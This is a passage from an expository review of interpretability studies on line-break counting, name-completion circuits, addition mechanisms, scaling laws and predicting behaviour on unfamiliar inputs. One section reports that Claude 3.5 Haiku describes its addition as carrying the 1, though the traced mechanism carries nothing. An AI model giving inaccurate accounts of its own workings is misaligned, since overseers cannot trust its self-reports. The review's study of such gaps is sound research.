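which is greatest when exactly δ characters remain. The formula contains only the difference between k and i, so one head can work for every width. But it gives the same value when the remaining space is a little more than δ as when it is a little less. With δ = 11, for instance, 5 and 17 remaining characters look identical. One of Haiku's boundary heads has the same trouble with 5 and 17, and the model resolves the ambiguity with further heads that have different offsets. Gurnee and colleagues had predicted that there would be more such heads after finding the first.

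In the last stage, the model combines the space remaining on the line with the length of the word it is about to predict. Late in the network, these two quantities are represented in directions nearly at right angles to each other, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues drew this boundary using averages and tested it on real text. Given one position where a line break came next and one where it didn't, the boundary ranked them correctly 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors arise because the model has to predict the next word as well as measure the space.

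They also intervened on the activations. Removing the six dimensions that hold the count greatly increased the model's errors only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" prompt they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for some other count c:

new activation = old activation − average for 42 + average for c

Changing the count c changed whether the model predicted a line break. This shows that the model uses the count, but the test covered only text similar to the text used to find the count.

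### The "@@" illusion

To find a more demanding test, Gurnee and colleagues looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. Some of these heads normally attend from one line break to the one before, which is presumably how they measure the line in between. In listings of code changes, the heads sometimes attended to the string "@@" instead. Programming tools use "@@" to mark where a block of changes begins, so it may make sense to count from there in a listing, though not in ordinary prose. If the heads respond to the string whatever the context, inserting it in prose should disrupt the model's measurement of the line.

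Gurnee and colleagues added "@@" to the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the lines. The heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted a line break, to which it had originally assigned a probability of 0.79.

Any unusual pair of characters might have had the same effect, so the researchers tested 180 two-character strings in the same two places, half of them a repeated character. Most moderately reduced the probability of a line break, but it was still the model's top prediction. Repeated characters disrupted the prediction no more than mixed ones. Only a few strings disrupted it substantially, and most of those, such as ">>" and "}}", come from code or separate one piece of text from another. Strings that received more attention from the counting heads also tended to lower the probability more.

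The paper lists seven highly disruptive strings, including "@@". A string picked at random from the 180 would have about a 4 per cent chance of being one of them, so luck is a poor explanation. A better alternative is that code punctuation makes the model treat the passage as code, where long lines are common. The link with attention doesn't rule this out, because code punctuation might affect the heads and the prediction separately.

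Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter. Inserting "@@" changed its answer, whichever option came first. When the text after "@@" was longer than the other line, the model picked the other line as shorter. This is expected if the model measures length from "@@". A general reluctance to break lines in code would not explain it, which makes that rival explanation less likely.

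The test still has important limits. The researchers who proposed the mechanism also chose the string, the prompt and where to insert the string, and the comparison with 180 strings used only one prompt. They had already seen the heads attend to "@@" in code, so they were uncertain only about whether the heads would also do this in prose and change the output. They did not predict how far the probability would fall. In a harder test, someone else would rank many strings by how strongly they attract the heads, then predict which would be most disruptive on new prompts.

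Gurnee and colleagues also did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width, or how it handles words made of several tokens. Their account of counting leaves out the MLPs, which affected the count about a quarter as much as the attention heads did.

### Line breaking in other models

Outsiders can't examine Haiku's activations, because Anthropic has not released its parameters. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looks for the same curve in public models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters.

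| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Variation in the count explained by a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 87% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 85% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% | 36% |

The accuracy range for GPT-2 covers four model sizes. Even the largest predicted far fewer line breaks than the much smaller Pythia-410m, which suggests that training data matters more than size. The curve was clear in most of the models but weak in GPT-2, which would be expected if good line breaking depends on the curve. However, Pythia-160m represents the count about as clearly as Pythia-410m but predicts far fewer line breaks, so a clear count is not enough for good line breaking. This is consistent with counting being only the first stage.

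The count was in a different place than in Haiku. In the public models, the probe worked best at a layer between 3 and 18, never at one of the first two.

This replication supports only part of the explanation, because T-Tech did not change any activations or test "@@". Every document also had the same line width, so the characters used and the characters remaining always added up to 150. A probe that predicts one will predict the other equally well, so these results can't show whether the models count up from the last line break or down to the next.

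### When both names appear twice

Wang and colleagues were the first to test their explanation of name completion. They had proposed that GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, so they reasoned that repeating the correct name should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives the drink. As a control, they added a sentence about John instead.

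| Added sentence | Mean logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| About John, the wrong answer | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| About Mary, the right answer | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control shows that an extra sentence alone does not hurt the model's performance. Wang and colleagues counted the result as a success because knowing the circuit had helped them find inputs that mislead the model. They admitted that people could have found such simple examples without knowing the circuit.

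The three-step algorithm also implies how large the drop in performance should be. It would discard both names, so the model should prefer the wrong one about half the time. The actual rate was 23.4 per cent, a little under halfway from the normal rate to 50 per cent. The explanation correctly predicted a drop but overestimated its size.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) used such prompts to test the explanation itself. The right name appeared twice in some prompts and three times in others, and they reported that GPT-2 small still chose it about 89 per cent of the time when it appeared twice. That figure seems to be an average margin converted to a probability, since a logit difference of 2.1 gives 1/(1 + e^(−2.1)) = 0.89, so it is not directly comparable with the 76.6 per cent that Wang and colleagues obtained by counting. Both figures are well above the 50 per cent that the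 algorithm implies.

### An artefact of isolating the circuit

Nainani and colleagues then ran the original 26-head circuit on its own and compared its margin between the two names with the full model's.

| Prompt type | Times the right name appears | Times the wrong name appears | Faithfulness (circuit's margin / model's margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 0.895 |
| Right name doubled | 2 | 2 | 1.285 |
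| Right name tripled | 3 | 2 | 2.586 |

If the model's margin on the doubled prompts is about 2.1, the circuit's must be about 2.7. A reader who assumes that higher scores are better would conclude that the circuit works best on the prompts where its algorithm should fail.

The cause is how researchers isolate the circuit. Wang and colleagues defined it as a list of heads at particular positions in the sentence. The Duplicate Token Heads, for example, belong to the circuit only at the second "John". The experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit, including those same heads at all other positions.

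On the doubled prompts, the full model detects that both "John" and "Mary" are repeated. The heads that would detect the repetition of "Mary" are outside the circuit when they act at the second "Mary", so the experimenter has silenced them there. The circuit therefore detects only the repetition of "John", and the S-Inhibition Heads steer the later heads away from "John" and towards the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 Hacking", after the usual abbreviation for the second mention of the subject.

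The score is even higher with three mentions of "Mary" for the same reason. The circuit can't detect the second or the third mention. If its margin stayed the same, the full model's margin would have to halve for the ratio to rise from 1.285 to 2.586.

This artefact is more serious than an ordinary measurement error because it biases the results in favour of the explanation. By choosing which positions to keep, the experimenter gives the circuit information about which repeated name matters. This makes little difference on the original prompts, where only one name is repeated. A researcher who tested the isolated circuit but not the full model on the new prompts would have concluded that the mechanism works on them.

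Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the doubled and tripled prompts. These circuits used all the original heads and added some connections between them. They shared about 92 and 85 per cent of their connections with the original circuit, respectively, and their faithfulness, again measured as a ratio of margins, was 0.765 and 0.778.

The overlap suggests that GPT-2 small handles the new prompts with largely the same machinery, but the percentages are less precise than they look. The unrounded figures, 91.66 and 84.61, match 11 of 12 connections and 11 of 13, so each may depend on one or two additions. Counting shared connections also reveals little about what the circuits compute. Dutta and Gurevych (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying sequences of common or rare tokens. The structural differences between the circuits suggested specialised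 roles but did not correspond to differences in function. If very different circuits can perform the same function, one or two extra connections might also change a circuit's function considerably.

### Name completion during training

Researchers can also test an explanation on a model that has only part of the proposed mechanism. Name completion is thought to require some attention heads that copy names and others that steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. A model with only the copying heads would not be expected to favour "Mary", and it might even favour "John", because that name appears twice.

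Pythia models go through such a period early in training. *Detection Without Suppression* (2026) covers 15 training runs in which accuracy at choosing between the two names falls below 50 per cent before recovering. During the dip, Pythia-160M is right 41 per cent of the time, yet a probe at the second mention of "John" detects with 99 per cent accuracy whether the name is a repeat.

The probe is already about 89 per cent accurate when the model's parameters are random, so at most ten percentage points of its accuracy reflect something the model has learned. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to detect repetition but not yet what to do about it.

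Changing the activations gives better evidence. The paper describes replacing the activation at the second "John" with one from a prompt in which no name repeats. This raised the logit difference by 0.94 during the dip and lowered it by 4.13 after recovery. Something at that position therefore pushes the model towards the wrong name early in training and towards the right one later.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studies the same dip in more detail and traces it to two processes that develop at different times. They measured Pythia-160M's lowest accuracy, 31.7 per cent, at step 2,000 of 143,000. The dip also appears in all nine additional training runs, which used different random starts or data orders, and with new names and sentence templates. The model's predictions of ordinary text keep improving during the dip, so its overall loss does not reveal it.

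Dahiya and Blondin also replaced the activation at the second "John" with random numbers of the same overall size. The logit difference rose by 0.920, almost as much as the 0.953 they got with a real activation from another prompt. These results show that removing the original activation raises the logit difference, but not that information about repetition was what lowered it.

To find the source of the wrong preference, they used one set of prompts to select heads that seemed to favour the repeated name, then tested these heads on different names and templates. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages improved the logit difference by 0.18 to 0.80 across the four models tested, with an improvement in every model. In another test, they changed only the information that these heads read from the first mention of the repeated name. The heads' contribution moved towards the substituted name,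 which is good evidence that the heads copy names rather than merely happening to raise the wrong name's logit.

The steering develops later in training. Dahiya and Blondin identified the head that most suppresses the repeated name in the fully trained Pythia-160M and traced it back through training.

| Stage of training | Head's attention to the second "John" | Head's direct effect on the score for "John" |
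|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy (step 2,000) | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 1,000 steps later | 85% | −1.34 |
| End of training | 93% | −6.22 |

This timing might be a coincidence, since many parts of a network change in a thousand steps. Dahiya and Blondin therefore copied the head's parameters from the finished model into the early one and left everything else unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to 0.849, and accuracy rose from 31.7 to 68.7 per cent. The transplant closed 35 per cent of the gap to the finished model's logit difference, and equivalent transplants in two larger Pythia models closed 68 and 41 per cent. Transplanting the head is a stronger test than removing it from the finished model, because damage can lower performance in many ways, but a head with the wrong function would be unlikely to repair this particular failure.

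The study does not explain why copying develops first. Its detailed analysis covers Pythia models, not GPT-2 small. Two GPT-2 models trained by other researchers and OLMo-1B show related reversals, but in OLMo-1B the early improvement was only 0.045, compared with a loss of 5.137 at the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin do not claim that all these models share one circuit.

### The surviving part of the name-completion explanation

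The evidence supports the division of labour between copying and steering. The model still uses all the original heads on the doubled and tripled prompts, and in the training study the two roles develop separately. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) also found, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, that the algorithm for name completion often stays the same while the heads that carry it out change. The roles are therefore a more durable part of the explanation than the list of 26 heads.

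The rule in the second step, "discard any name that appears more than once", has not held up. Some of the original evidence already supported a different rule. Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on both which name is repeated and where it first appeared, and that the position signal has the larger effect. When they altered the position information coming from the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, the logit difference fell at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Changing the name while keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

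The model therefore seems to follow pointers to places in the sentence, rather than listing the names and crossing some off. When both names appear twice, there are two pointers, one to the first "John" and one to the first "Mary". Wang and colleagues saw the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second mention of both names on these prompts, and said they did not fully understand what happens next. If the pointer to "John" usually has more influence, that would explain why the model still tends to choose "Mary", but by a smaller margin. To test this, an experimenter could weaken each pointer separately in the full model and check whether the preference shifts towards the name whose pointer was weakened.

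## Mechanisms proposed for arithmetic and for scaling laws

Researchers had one main explanation to test for name completion, but they have three for addition in language models, all published within six months. They also have several for scaling laws, the regular fall in a language model's loss as the model grows. For both addition and scaling laws, the rival explanations often predict the same behaviour, and researchers have rarely measured the behaviour on which the predictions differ.

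### The errors in short sums

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0 per cent right, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent. All three did worse on larger numbers. Each model reads a number like 59 as a single token and gives its answer as a single token, so it can't write out the working digit by digit.

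When GPT-J gives a wrong number when adding, the number is ten too low 45.7 per cent of the time and ten too high 27.9 per cent. So 85 and 105 are more typical wrong answers to 36 + 59 than 94 or 96. A good explanation of how GPT-J adds should account for this pattern.

### A collection of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Using activation patching, they found a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers compute the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of these layers were enough to perform most of this computation.

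Most of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One activates when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one number, such as whether it is even. Several rules apply to 226 − 68, and each slightly raises the logit of 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and argue that the models neither follow a general algorithm nor memorise individual sums.

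The experimenters matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule, then silenced neurons to test the classification. Silencing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that the rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and usually lowered it less on other problems. On individual problems, silencing the neurons whose rules applied impaired performance far more than silencing the same number of neurons whose rules did not. This is good evidence for the rules, because the experimenters used only the problem and its answer to choose which neurons to silence.

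The explanation accounts less well for errors. A model might fail because too few rules apply to a problem, or because the rules that apply give the right answer too little support. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, which counts against the first possibility. Total support for the right answer was slightly lower on those problems, which fits the second. But this difference is too small to explain most of the errors, and low support for the right answer does not determine which wrong number the model outputs.

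The circuit also scored 0.96 for faithfulness, which measures how high the right answer's logit is relative to the highest logit, after subtracting an empty circuit's score. Faithfulness was measured only on problems the full model gets right, so the score provides no evidence about the model's errors.

### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how the models represent numbers. In GPT-J's activations they found a straight line along which numbers increase, and patterns that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, each forming a circle. On the circle with period 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a point. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a helix, the shape made by stretching a circle along a line. They propose that the models add by combining angles, as in the Clock method that small networks use for modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly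 in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers' helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested the helix representation by replacing GPT-J's activation for the first number in a sum with its activation for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the new sum's answer by 8.34. An activation reconstructed from the helix alone raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit any data. But on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the statistical summary did better than the helix, so the helix probably leaves out part of how GPT-J represents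 numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step, in which the MLPs turn two helices into a third. They suppose that the model uses trigonometric identities, but the Pizza method for modular addition also starts from circles and combines them differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect, and they suspect that this model also uses other algorithms. Their evidence is therefore strongest for a model that gets a fifth of its sums wrong, and weaker for Llama, which gets nearly all of them right.

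The helix does explain why errors of ten are common. Suppose that the model scores each possible answer by how well it matches the sum on the four circles, and that all four count equally. For an answer that is off by d,

score = cos(2πd/2) + cos(2πd/5) + cos(2πd/10) + cos(2πd/100)

The right answer scores 4. An answer off by ten scores 3.81, because only the largest circle distinguishes it from the right one, while an answer off by one scores 1.12. The real model surely weights the circles unequally and also uses the line, but a little noise would still make errors of ten more likely than errors of one.

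Kantamneni and Tegmark first tested a more familiar explanation, that GPT-J fails to carry. If so, answers that are ten too low should come mainly from sums whose last digits add up to ten or more. They found no significant tendency, and a strong one would probably have shown up among the several hundred such errors. They then examined GPT-J's final logits, which most often rise and fall with a period of ten and also tend to be higher for smaller numbers. This would explain why answers are too low more often than too high.

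The explanation from the logits almost restates the errors, since a model's answer is the token with the highest logit. The circles are a better explanation because Kantamneni and Tegmark found them in the activations for single numbers, without looking at any mistakes. A stronger test would weaken only the line and the largest circle. Errors of ten should then become more common, while the last digit should usually stay right.

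### Two paths for 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same Anthropic model as in the study of line breaking. They built an approximate copy of the model with features in place of its MLP neurons, and traced how these features affected one another on a single prompt. For 36 + 59, the copy works along two paths at once:

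1. On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92.
2. On the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
3. The two results together favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

Haiku carries nothing from the ones to the tens, and it doesn't need to as long as the rough path's estimate is within 5 of the true sum. If the estimate were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be ten too low. If the last-digit path failed, the answer would be about the right size but have the wrong last digit. This account predicts both kinds of error, one of which is common in GPT-J. But GPT-J is a different model, and Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse Haiku's addition mistakes.

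Lindsey and colleagues also tested the last-digit path outside ordinary sums. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in academic references, where the model can predict a year of publication by adding a journal's volume number to the year before the journal began. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the sum is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Only the last digit changed, and it matched the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18.

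This is the most precise test of the three accounts, because damage to an important component could produce any of many wrong years, only one of which matches the altered sum. But it is a single example, and Lindsey and colleagues chose their cases from prompts on which the method worked well. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

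### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. When they traced how the model produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before. Haiku's description is right that it adds the ones digits separately, but wrong that it carries the 1.

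According to the researchers, Haiku learned to describe addition differently from how it learned to add. It learned to describe addition by imitating explanations written by people, most of whom carry. It would therefore probably have given the same description whether it carried or not, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Even if the researchers had found a carrying step, the model's description would hardly have been independent confirmation. Anthropic made a related comparison when it announced the research, noting that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

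### Rival accounts or different levels?

| Account | Errors it leads one to expect | Check against actual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | Problems where the active rules give the right answer little support | Slight difference between 50 right and 50 wrong answers in Llama 3 8B |
| Helix | Mostly off by ten, rarely by one | 73.6 per cent of GPT-J's wrong numbers are off by ten |
| Two paths | Off by ten if the rough path fails, wrong last digit if the other fails | None reported for Haiku |

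The three accounts overlap considerably. A neuron that detects sums between 150 and 180 estimates the approximate sum, as the rough path does, and one that detects even numbers could get its information from the helix's circle with period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons as mixtures of waves with the helix's periods. With these approximations, the model achieved about 75 per cent of its performance with the real values. The helix may therefore describe the neurons' inputs, while the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with them.

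Researchers still disagree about how the parts combine. Nikankin and colleagues describe a collection of separate rules and consider periodic features only part of the mechanism. In the helix account, one geometric operation covers every pair of numbers. Errors of ten can't distinguish these accounts, because any model that handles size and last digit separately would tend to make them.

Errors in the last digit would be more useful. If a model learned a separate rule for each pair of digits, it might have a bad rule for 6 and 9 but a good one for 7 and 8, although both pairs add to 15. If it combines angles the same way for every pair, such differences should be smaller. An experimenter could also rotate the first number's angle on the period-10 circle by one digit and check whether the answer's last digit changes by one, whatever the second number is. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B would be the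 best models to start with, because both research teams have studied them.

### The power law for loss

Scaling laws describe a much broader regularity than addition. Jared Kaplan and colleagues first measured them in language models in 2020. As a model gets larger, its loss on ordinary text falls according to a power law:

loss = A / N^α + constant

where N is the number of parameters. The constant is the part of the loss that a larger model can't remove, partly because the next word is often genuinely uncertain. For the models in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, α is 0.35 ± 0.02, so a model with ten times as many parameters has about 45 per cent as much removable loss (10^−0.35 = 0.45).

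The formula doesn't describe what happens inside a model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes a mechanism based on width, the length m of the list of numbers a model keeps at each position. Language models represent far more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. GPT-2 small, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and a width of 768.

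### Why interference falls with width

At most m directions can all be at right angles to one another in m dimensions. With more features than that, some directions must overlap. Suppose that feature j has strength 1 and feature i is absent. If unit vectors w_i and w_j represent them, reading off feature i gives the overlap w_i · w_j instead of zero:

squared error = (w_i · w_j)²

The squared components of a unit vector along m perpendicular axes sum to 1, so each averages 1/m. The squared overlap of two typical directions is therefore also about 1/m. If the number of features stays the same, doubling the width m halves the interference.

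Training can't get round this by arranging the vectors cleverly. For ν unit vectors in m dimensions, with ν at least m,

largest squared overlap ≥ (ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

which is close to 1/m when ν is much larger than m. With 50,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, the limit is about 0.0013, equivalent to an angle of roughly 88 degrees. The overlap between any two features is tiny, but there are tens of thousands of features.

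Language models are trained with a loss based on the probability of the right token, not on squared error. Liu and colleagues use an approximation for small overlaps to show that the part of this loss that depends on width is also proportional to the squared overlaps.

They tested the idea in a small network trained to compress 10,240 features into between 8 and 1,024 numbers (its width) and then reconstruct them. They could make the network represent either all the features with some overlap or only the most common ones without overlap. When it represented all of them, the loss fell as width to the power −1.01, −1.0 or −0.89 for three quite different patterns of feature frequency. With only the most common features represented, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did too.

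### The exponent in language models

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of public models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. All the token vectors had substantial length, as expected if the models represent every token. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m, but the data were so noisy that Liu and colleagues did not fit a line.

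The loss itself fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. The paper also converted the Chinchilla result to an exponent for width. The number of parameters in those models grew as width to the power 2.52, which gives an exponent of 2.52 × 0.35 = 0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are fairly close to 1 in size, but each falls short by about twice its stated uncertainty.

The fit had 18 adjustable parameters: the exponent, a shared coefficient, and a constant for each of 16 combinations of model family and dataset. Letting the constants vary is reasonable because some text is harder to predict, but it also makes it easier for one curve to fit all the data.

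A bigger problem is that wider models usually also have more layers. Liu and colleagues divide the removable loss into a part that depends on width and a part that depends on depth, but they have no formula for the depth part. They expect the two parts to fall at similar rates in well-proportioned models. If that is wrong, a total exponent near 1 could be a coincidence, as with Drude's two cancelling errors. Training models of different widths with the same number of layers would be a more direct test.

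### Other routes to a power law

In the quantization model of Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023), a network learns separate skills whose importance follows a power law. Suppose that the kth commonest skill occurs with frequency proportional to 1/k^a, where a is greater than 1, and that a model learns the K commonest. The remaining loss is the total frequency of the skills it lacks:

loss ≈ sum of 1/k^a for k > K, which is proportional to 1/K^(a−1)

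If K grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a = 1.35 gives the Chinchilla exponent of 0.35. On this view, a smooth curve could be the sum of many small jumps, each from learning one skill. But nobody can choose a in advance without an independent way to list and count the skills. The interference theory's exponent of 1 is more impressive because it comes from geometry.

An exponent close to 1 would still not confirm interference, because a third kind of model predicts the same value. If a network averages m noisy copies of the same calculation, the squared error also falls as 1/m. Liu and colleagues reply that this argument applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task needs, which is probably not true of language models.

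### Telling the explanations apart

One useful experiment would be to vary how common different features are in the training data and measure how the loss depends on width. Under the quantization model, the exponent should change with the data, but under the interference theory it should stay at 1 unless the frequencies are very unequal. In the small network, Liu and colleagues found an exponent of roughly the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1).

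| Frequency exponent a | Loss exponent if rare skills are missing | Loss exponent from interference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The middle column assumes that the number of skills a model learns is proportional to its width. The first two rows are the better test, because 2(a − 1) overestimated the exponent in networks wide enough to keep all their features nearly at right angles. Liu and colleagues measured frequency exponents close to 1 for tokens in ordinary text, well within the range where interference should give a scaling exponent of 1. This measurement doesn't rule out the quantization model, because the skills in that model need not be tokens.

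Researchers could also look at individual predictions instead of the average loss. If models gain separate skills, larger models should start to succeed at particular kinds of prediction quite suddenly, beginning with the most common. If interference is the main cause, many kinds of prediction should improve gradually together. Interference also implies that a small model should give too much probability to tokens whose vectors overlap with the correct token's vector. That would be harder to test, because words like "cats" and "dogs" can follow the same text, and their vectors may overlap for that reason alone.

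Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that researchers are starting to develop a "learning mechanics", which would predict overall quantities such as loss from first principles. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two fields to help each other. But they list predicting scaling-law exponents in advance as an open problem. The interference theory solves only part of it, since Liu and colleagues concede that they can't predict the exponent for the total number of parameters without a formula for depth.

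They expect the relationship to change in larger models. Developers seem to have scaled models from about 70 billion to 700 billion parameters mainly by adding depth, so interference should account for less of the improvement in that range. If the loss kept falling at the same rate while the width and the overlaps barely changed, interference could not be the main reason for the improvement there.

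## Forecasting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from internal structure

Each rival explanation of addition or of scaling laws is meant to identify the real cause of a behaviour, but predicting how a model will handle new inputs may not require knowing the real cause. The results of two 2025 studies seem to conflict on this point. In one, the internal features that cause a language model's answers best predicted which of its answers to unfamiliar prompts were right. In the other, attention patterns in small networks predicted how they would treat unfamiliar inputs, although some of these patterns seemed to work against the behaviour they predicted.

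### Counterfactual simulation

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, start from tasks whose mechanisms earlier researchers had at least partly worked out. For name completion, the mechanism includes a variable for position, which indicates whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has set this variable properly on a new prompt:

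1. Using prompts that the model answers correctly, find the directions in its activations that hold the variable. A search program adjusts the directions until interchange interventions on them give the outputs that the explanation implies.
2. Run the model on the new prompt and record its activations along those directions.
3. Transplant these values into several familiar prompts, leaving the rest of the activations there unchanged.
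4. Count how often the model then gives the output that the explanation implies. A high count predicts that its answer to the new prompt is right.

Suppose the right answer to a new prompt with unusual names is the first name, while the right answer to a familiar prompt about Tom and Anna is the second name, Anna. If the values transplanted from the new prompt into the familiar one represent "first", the model should now answer "Tom". If it switches to the first name in nine out of ten familiar prompts, the score is 0.9. If the unusual names kept the model from working out the position, it will switch less often, and its answer to the new prompt is suspect.

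The method assumes that a consistently correct model solves the task in one systematic way, and that a correct answer reached any other way would be luck. A model might get a low score for a correct answer because it solved the new prompt by another route. It might also get a high score for a wrong answer because it set the variable firmly to the wrong value.

The experimenter also needs to know which output to expect. For name completion, Huang and colleagues allow the expected position to come from either the new prompt or the model's own answer to it. An experimenter who works out the position from the prompt has already solved the task and could grade the model's answer directly. A good score then shows that the variable determines whether the model succeeds, but nobody would need it as a forecast. Using the model's own answer is more practical because it requires no answer key.

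Huang and colleagues also propose value probing, which takes less compute and needs no transplants. They train a simple classifier on familiar prompts to distinguish the variable's possible values. The score for a new prompt is the classifier's confidence in the most likely value, so an activation halfway between "first" and "second" gets a low score, which suggests the model will answer wrongly.

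### Ten changes that should not matter

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta. It had to complete names, judge whether a price lay between two bounds, name a city's country, answer multiple-choice questions, and obey an instruction to feign ignorance of the Harry Potter books. For each task, the researchers altered the prompts in two ways that should not affect the right answer, such as adding typos or labelling the multiple-choice options "Alfa" and "Bravo" instead of A and B. Accuracy fell every time. The largest drop, from 98 to 71 per cent, came when they rewrote name completion as a story followed by a question.

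They scored each method by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC-ROC), the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. One baseline was the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its own output. Another was a probe trained on right and wrong answers to predict correctness from the activations at the prompt's last token.

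| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence (best version) | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Price range, different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| City's country, translated prompt | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Multiple choice, misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
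| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. The advantage was large for name completion, where the mechanism is well understood, and small for multiple choice, where the questions range from law to algebra and share little except their format. On unaltered multiple-choice questions, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785).

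Confidence became less useful as the task got harder. In one version of the city task, the prompt began with two example cities from the same country. The model was right 89 per cent of the time when the examples came from Vietnam but 72 per cent when they came from Suriname. Between those cases, the AUC-ROC fell from 0.90 to 0.69 for the simplest confidence score but stayed at 0.93 for counterfactual simulation.

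Counterfactual simulation uses both a different part of the activations and a different procedure, so these comparisons don't separate the effects of the two. A fairer test of causal features is to train the same kind of probe on the causal variable and on the directions outside it. The probe on the causal variable did better for seven of the ten changes. With Chinese names it scored 0.806, against 0.541 for the probe on the other directions. In two of the three exceptions the difference was 0.01 or less, but on the rewritten name-completion prompts the probe on the causal variable did clearly worse (0.665 against 0.749).

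A feature can have a causal role and still be a poor predictor. Value probing used the same position variable as counterfactual simulation, yet scored only 0.611 with Chinese names. Huang and colleagues also found activations in early layers that strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly. They think the model computes these activations easily whether or not it then answers correctly.

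### Two rules for the same brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked for a forecast before a network had seen any unfamiliar input. They trained 270 small Transformers, with one to three layers, to accept or reject strings of brackets. The training examples fit two rules:

- Counting: accept a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
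- Nesting: accept it only if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point from left to right.

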